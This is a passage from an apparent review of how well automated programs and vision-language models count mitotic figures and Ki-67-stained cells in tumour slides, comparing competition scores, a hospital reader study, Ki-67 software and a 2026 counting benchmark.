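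The organisers blame the fall on training data with too little variety, which is plausible, but there may be a simpler cause. A model with the same error rates everywhere would keep its recall but lose precision wherever look-alikes are more common, which is what happened. The difficult regions would need six times as many look-alikes per real figure as the hotspots to produce the six-fold rise in false marks per real figure. That doesn't seem like much for regions that a pathologist picked for their look-alikes. The organisers also labelled look-alikes, so they could test this by reporting the share that models marked as real figures in each kind of region.

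A laboratory can't choose a model for whole slides by its hotspot score. Across the models, the correlation between F1 in hotspots and F1 in difficult regions was 0.36, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.75. Combining several models, a common way to raise scores, added an average of 2.2 points in difficult regions, compared with a gap of 25.6 points between those regions and hotspots. The organisers advise against using current models on whole slides without specific validation.

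### Differences between tumour types

The median F1 ranged from 0.444 for human glioblastoma to 0.808 for canine haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of blood vessel cells. In difficult regions it ranged from 0.010 for glioblastoma to 0.634 for feline lymphoma.

Much of this spread could come from differences in the number of mitotic figures. The glioblastomas had 36 in all and the feline lymphomas 657, in about 30 regions each. A model that found every figure but made one false mark per region would have an F1 of 0.71 on the glioblastomas and 0.98 on the lymphomas. The F1 of 0.010 in the difficult glioblastoma regions means that models got almost nothing right there, but those regions had so few figures that the score is weak evidence about how well models recognise dividing brain tumour cells.

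The scanner is another possible cause. Both new tumour types came from a hospital in Szeged, Hungary, whose scans had about twice the resolution of the others. With only ten or twelve patients per type, the competition can't separate the effects of tumour, hospital and scanner.

### Sixty other studies

Most published scores come from easier tests. Of the 60 method papers in Albahri and colleagues' review, only nine tested a model on a different dataset from the one used in training, and 46 covered breast cancer. They rated the risk of bias high in 50 papers and unclear in the other ten. In 46 papers, they found a high risk in how the model was developed and tested, and 50 papers didn't explain the reference standard well enough to judge it. One reviewer made these judgements and another audited them, so a second team might grade some papers differently.

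The range of F1 scores depends heavily on who set the test:

| Dataset | Researchers' own split | Organisers' test | Model trained on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPR 2014 | 0.44–0.96 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.49–0.51 |
| TUPAC16 | 0.74–0.95 | 0.68–0.81 | 0.64–0.83 |
| MIDOG 2021 | 0.68–0.94 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.70–0.76 |
| MIDOG 2022 | 0.77–0.87 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The columns contain different models, and some cells rest on one to three papers, so the table doesn't measure how much a score falls when the test gets harder. But the scores above 0.9 all come from splits that the researchers made themselves. Dataset names can also mislead, because the organisers of the 2014 competition kept its test labels private, and one paper that reports scores on the "test" images used labels that somebody made afterwards. Readers should check who made a paper's split before comparing its F1 with another paper's.

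### A routine laboratory

Simmat and colleagues tested their breast cancer program on slides from daily practice at a French hospital and on two public datasets. The formula for the total gives very different count errors for the same program:

| Slides | Recall | Precision | F1 | Program's total against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.438 | 0.276 | 0.34 | 59% too many |
| MITOS-ATYPIA | 0.396 | 0.286 | 0.33 | 38% too many |
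| MIDOG 2022 | 0.331 | 0.372 | 0.35 | 11% too few |

They describe these results as stable and as evidence that the program generalises. F1 is almost the same on all three sets, but a hospital that set its cut-offs on slides like those in MIDOG 2022 would overcount badly on slides like the French ones.

Nobody proposed using the program alone, though. The two junior pathologists in the study had its help on half of their 50 slides in the first session and on the other half in the second. Their results against the three experts' agreed scores were:

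| Experts' score | Slides | Right without help | Right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 55 of 58 readings | 55 of 58 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Without the program's help, the two pathologists matched the experts in 63 of 100 readings. Scoring every slide 1 would have matched in 58. All of the improvement with help came on slides with more mitotic figures, where the pathologists had probably missed the most active area when working alone. With help, their counting areas overlapped the program's hotspots on 80 and 90 per cent of slides, up from 46 and 62 per cent.

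Despite the program's many false marks, the pathologists didn't put slides with a score of 1 into higher categories any more often, so they presumably rejected those marks. This is the best argument for a tool with a poor F1, since it shows a person where to look and the person decides what to count. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two pathologists at one hospital. Even with the program's help, they disagreed with the experts on two thirds of the readings of slides with a score of 2.

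### Ki-67 software

The Ki-67 stain marks the cells to count, but software still has to exclude stained cells that don't belong to the tumour. *Comparing non-machine learning vs. machine learning methods for Ki67 scoring* (Mola, Weishaupt and colleagues, 2025) tested this cell by cell in neuroendocrine tumours of the digestive tract. The researchers compared ImageScope, which uses fixed rules for colour and shape, with a neural network they trained on 29 tumours using Aiforia, a commercial platform. The test set was 80 small squares, each with about 200 cells, from ten other tumours. One pathologist marked every tumour cell twice, six months apart, and the second set of marks was the reference.

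All the tumours had an index below 5 per cent, near the 3 per cent cut-off between grades 1 and 2. Few cells stain in such tumours, so even a few counting errors matter.

| | ImageScope | Aiforia |
|---|---|---|
| All tumour cells: precision / recall | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| Stained tumour cells: precision / recall | 0.39 / 0.98 | 0.58 / 0.88 |
| Implied total of stained cells | 2.5 times the reference | 1.5 times |
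| Implied index | 2.2 times the reference | 1.5 times |
| ICC of the index with the pathologist | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The totals implied by the published precision and recall are approximate, because those figures seem to be medians. At these rates, Aiforia would measure a true index of 2 per cent as 2.9 per cent, which is just inside grade 1, and ImageScope would measure it as 4.5 per cent, which is grade 2. In the actual test, ImageScope changed the grade of one tumour in ten and Aiforia changed none. Aiforia overcounted stained cells by about half, even though an ICC of 0.86 counts as good on Koo and Li's scale.

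ImageScope counted stained lymphocytes and other non-tumour cells, and split unevenly stained nuclei into several. Aiforia made fewer of these mistakes. Some of its false marks were tumour cells with faint staining, which the pathologist had been told to ignore. Other laboratories count staining of any strength, and by their rule those marks would have been correct. Because the reference counts came from one pathologist, the study can't show how much of the overcount another pathologist would have accepted.

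Because the index is a ratio, errors can also cancel out. A program that overcounts both kinds of tumour cell can still get the percentage right. Many tests report only the index, so they would not show the overcounting.

### General vision-language models

People can also ask a general vision-language model, an AI system that answers questions about images in words, to count cells in a picture of tissue. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *See, Measure, and Reason* with 759 questions about 553 images, each 51 to 128 micrometres wide. The questions asked, for example, which quarter of an image had the most lymphocytes. They derived the correct counts from existing labels of individual nuclei, and four pathologists reviewed the questions.

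Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 59 per cent, but their counts were less accurate. A count passed if it was within one cell or 10 per cent of the reference, whichever was larger, and only 29.6 per cent of the counts required from Gemini passed. Even when Gemini answered correctly and gave all the counts, 68 per cent of those counts failed, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-5.5. In one image, Gemini picked the correct region but reported 12 lymphocytes where the labels had 7.

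This is decent evidence that these two models were poor at counting nuclei when they were tested in September 2026, but it has limits. Zhang and colleagues were also presenting their own model, which did better (47 per cent of its counts passed), and they capped each reply at 512 tokens, a few hundred words, which could handicap a model that works through an image at length. They didn't ask pathologists to count under the same rule, so the share of human counts that would pass is unknown. The test had no questions about mitotic figures, which are much harder to recognise than the common cell types it covered.
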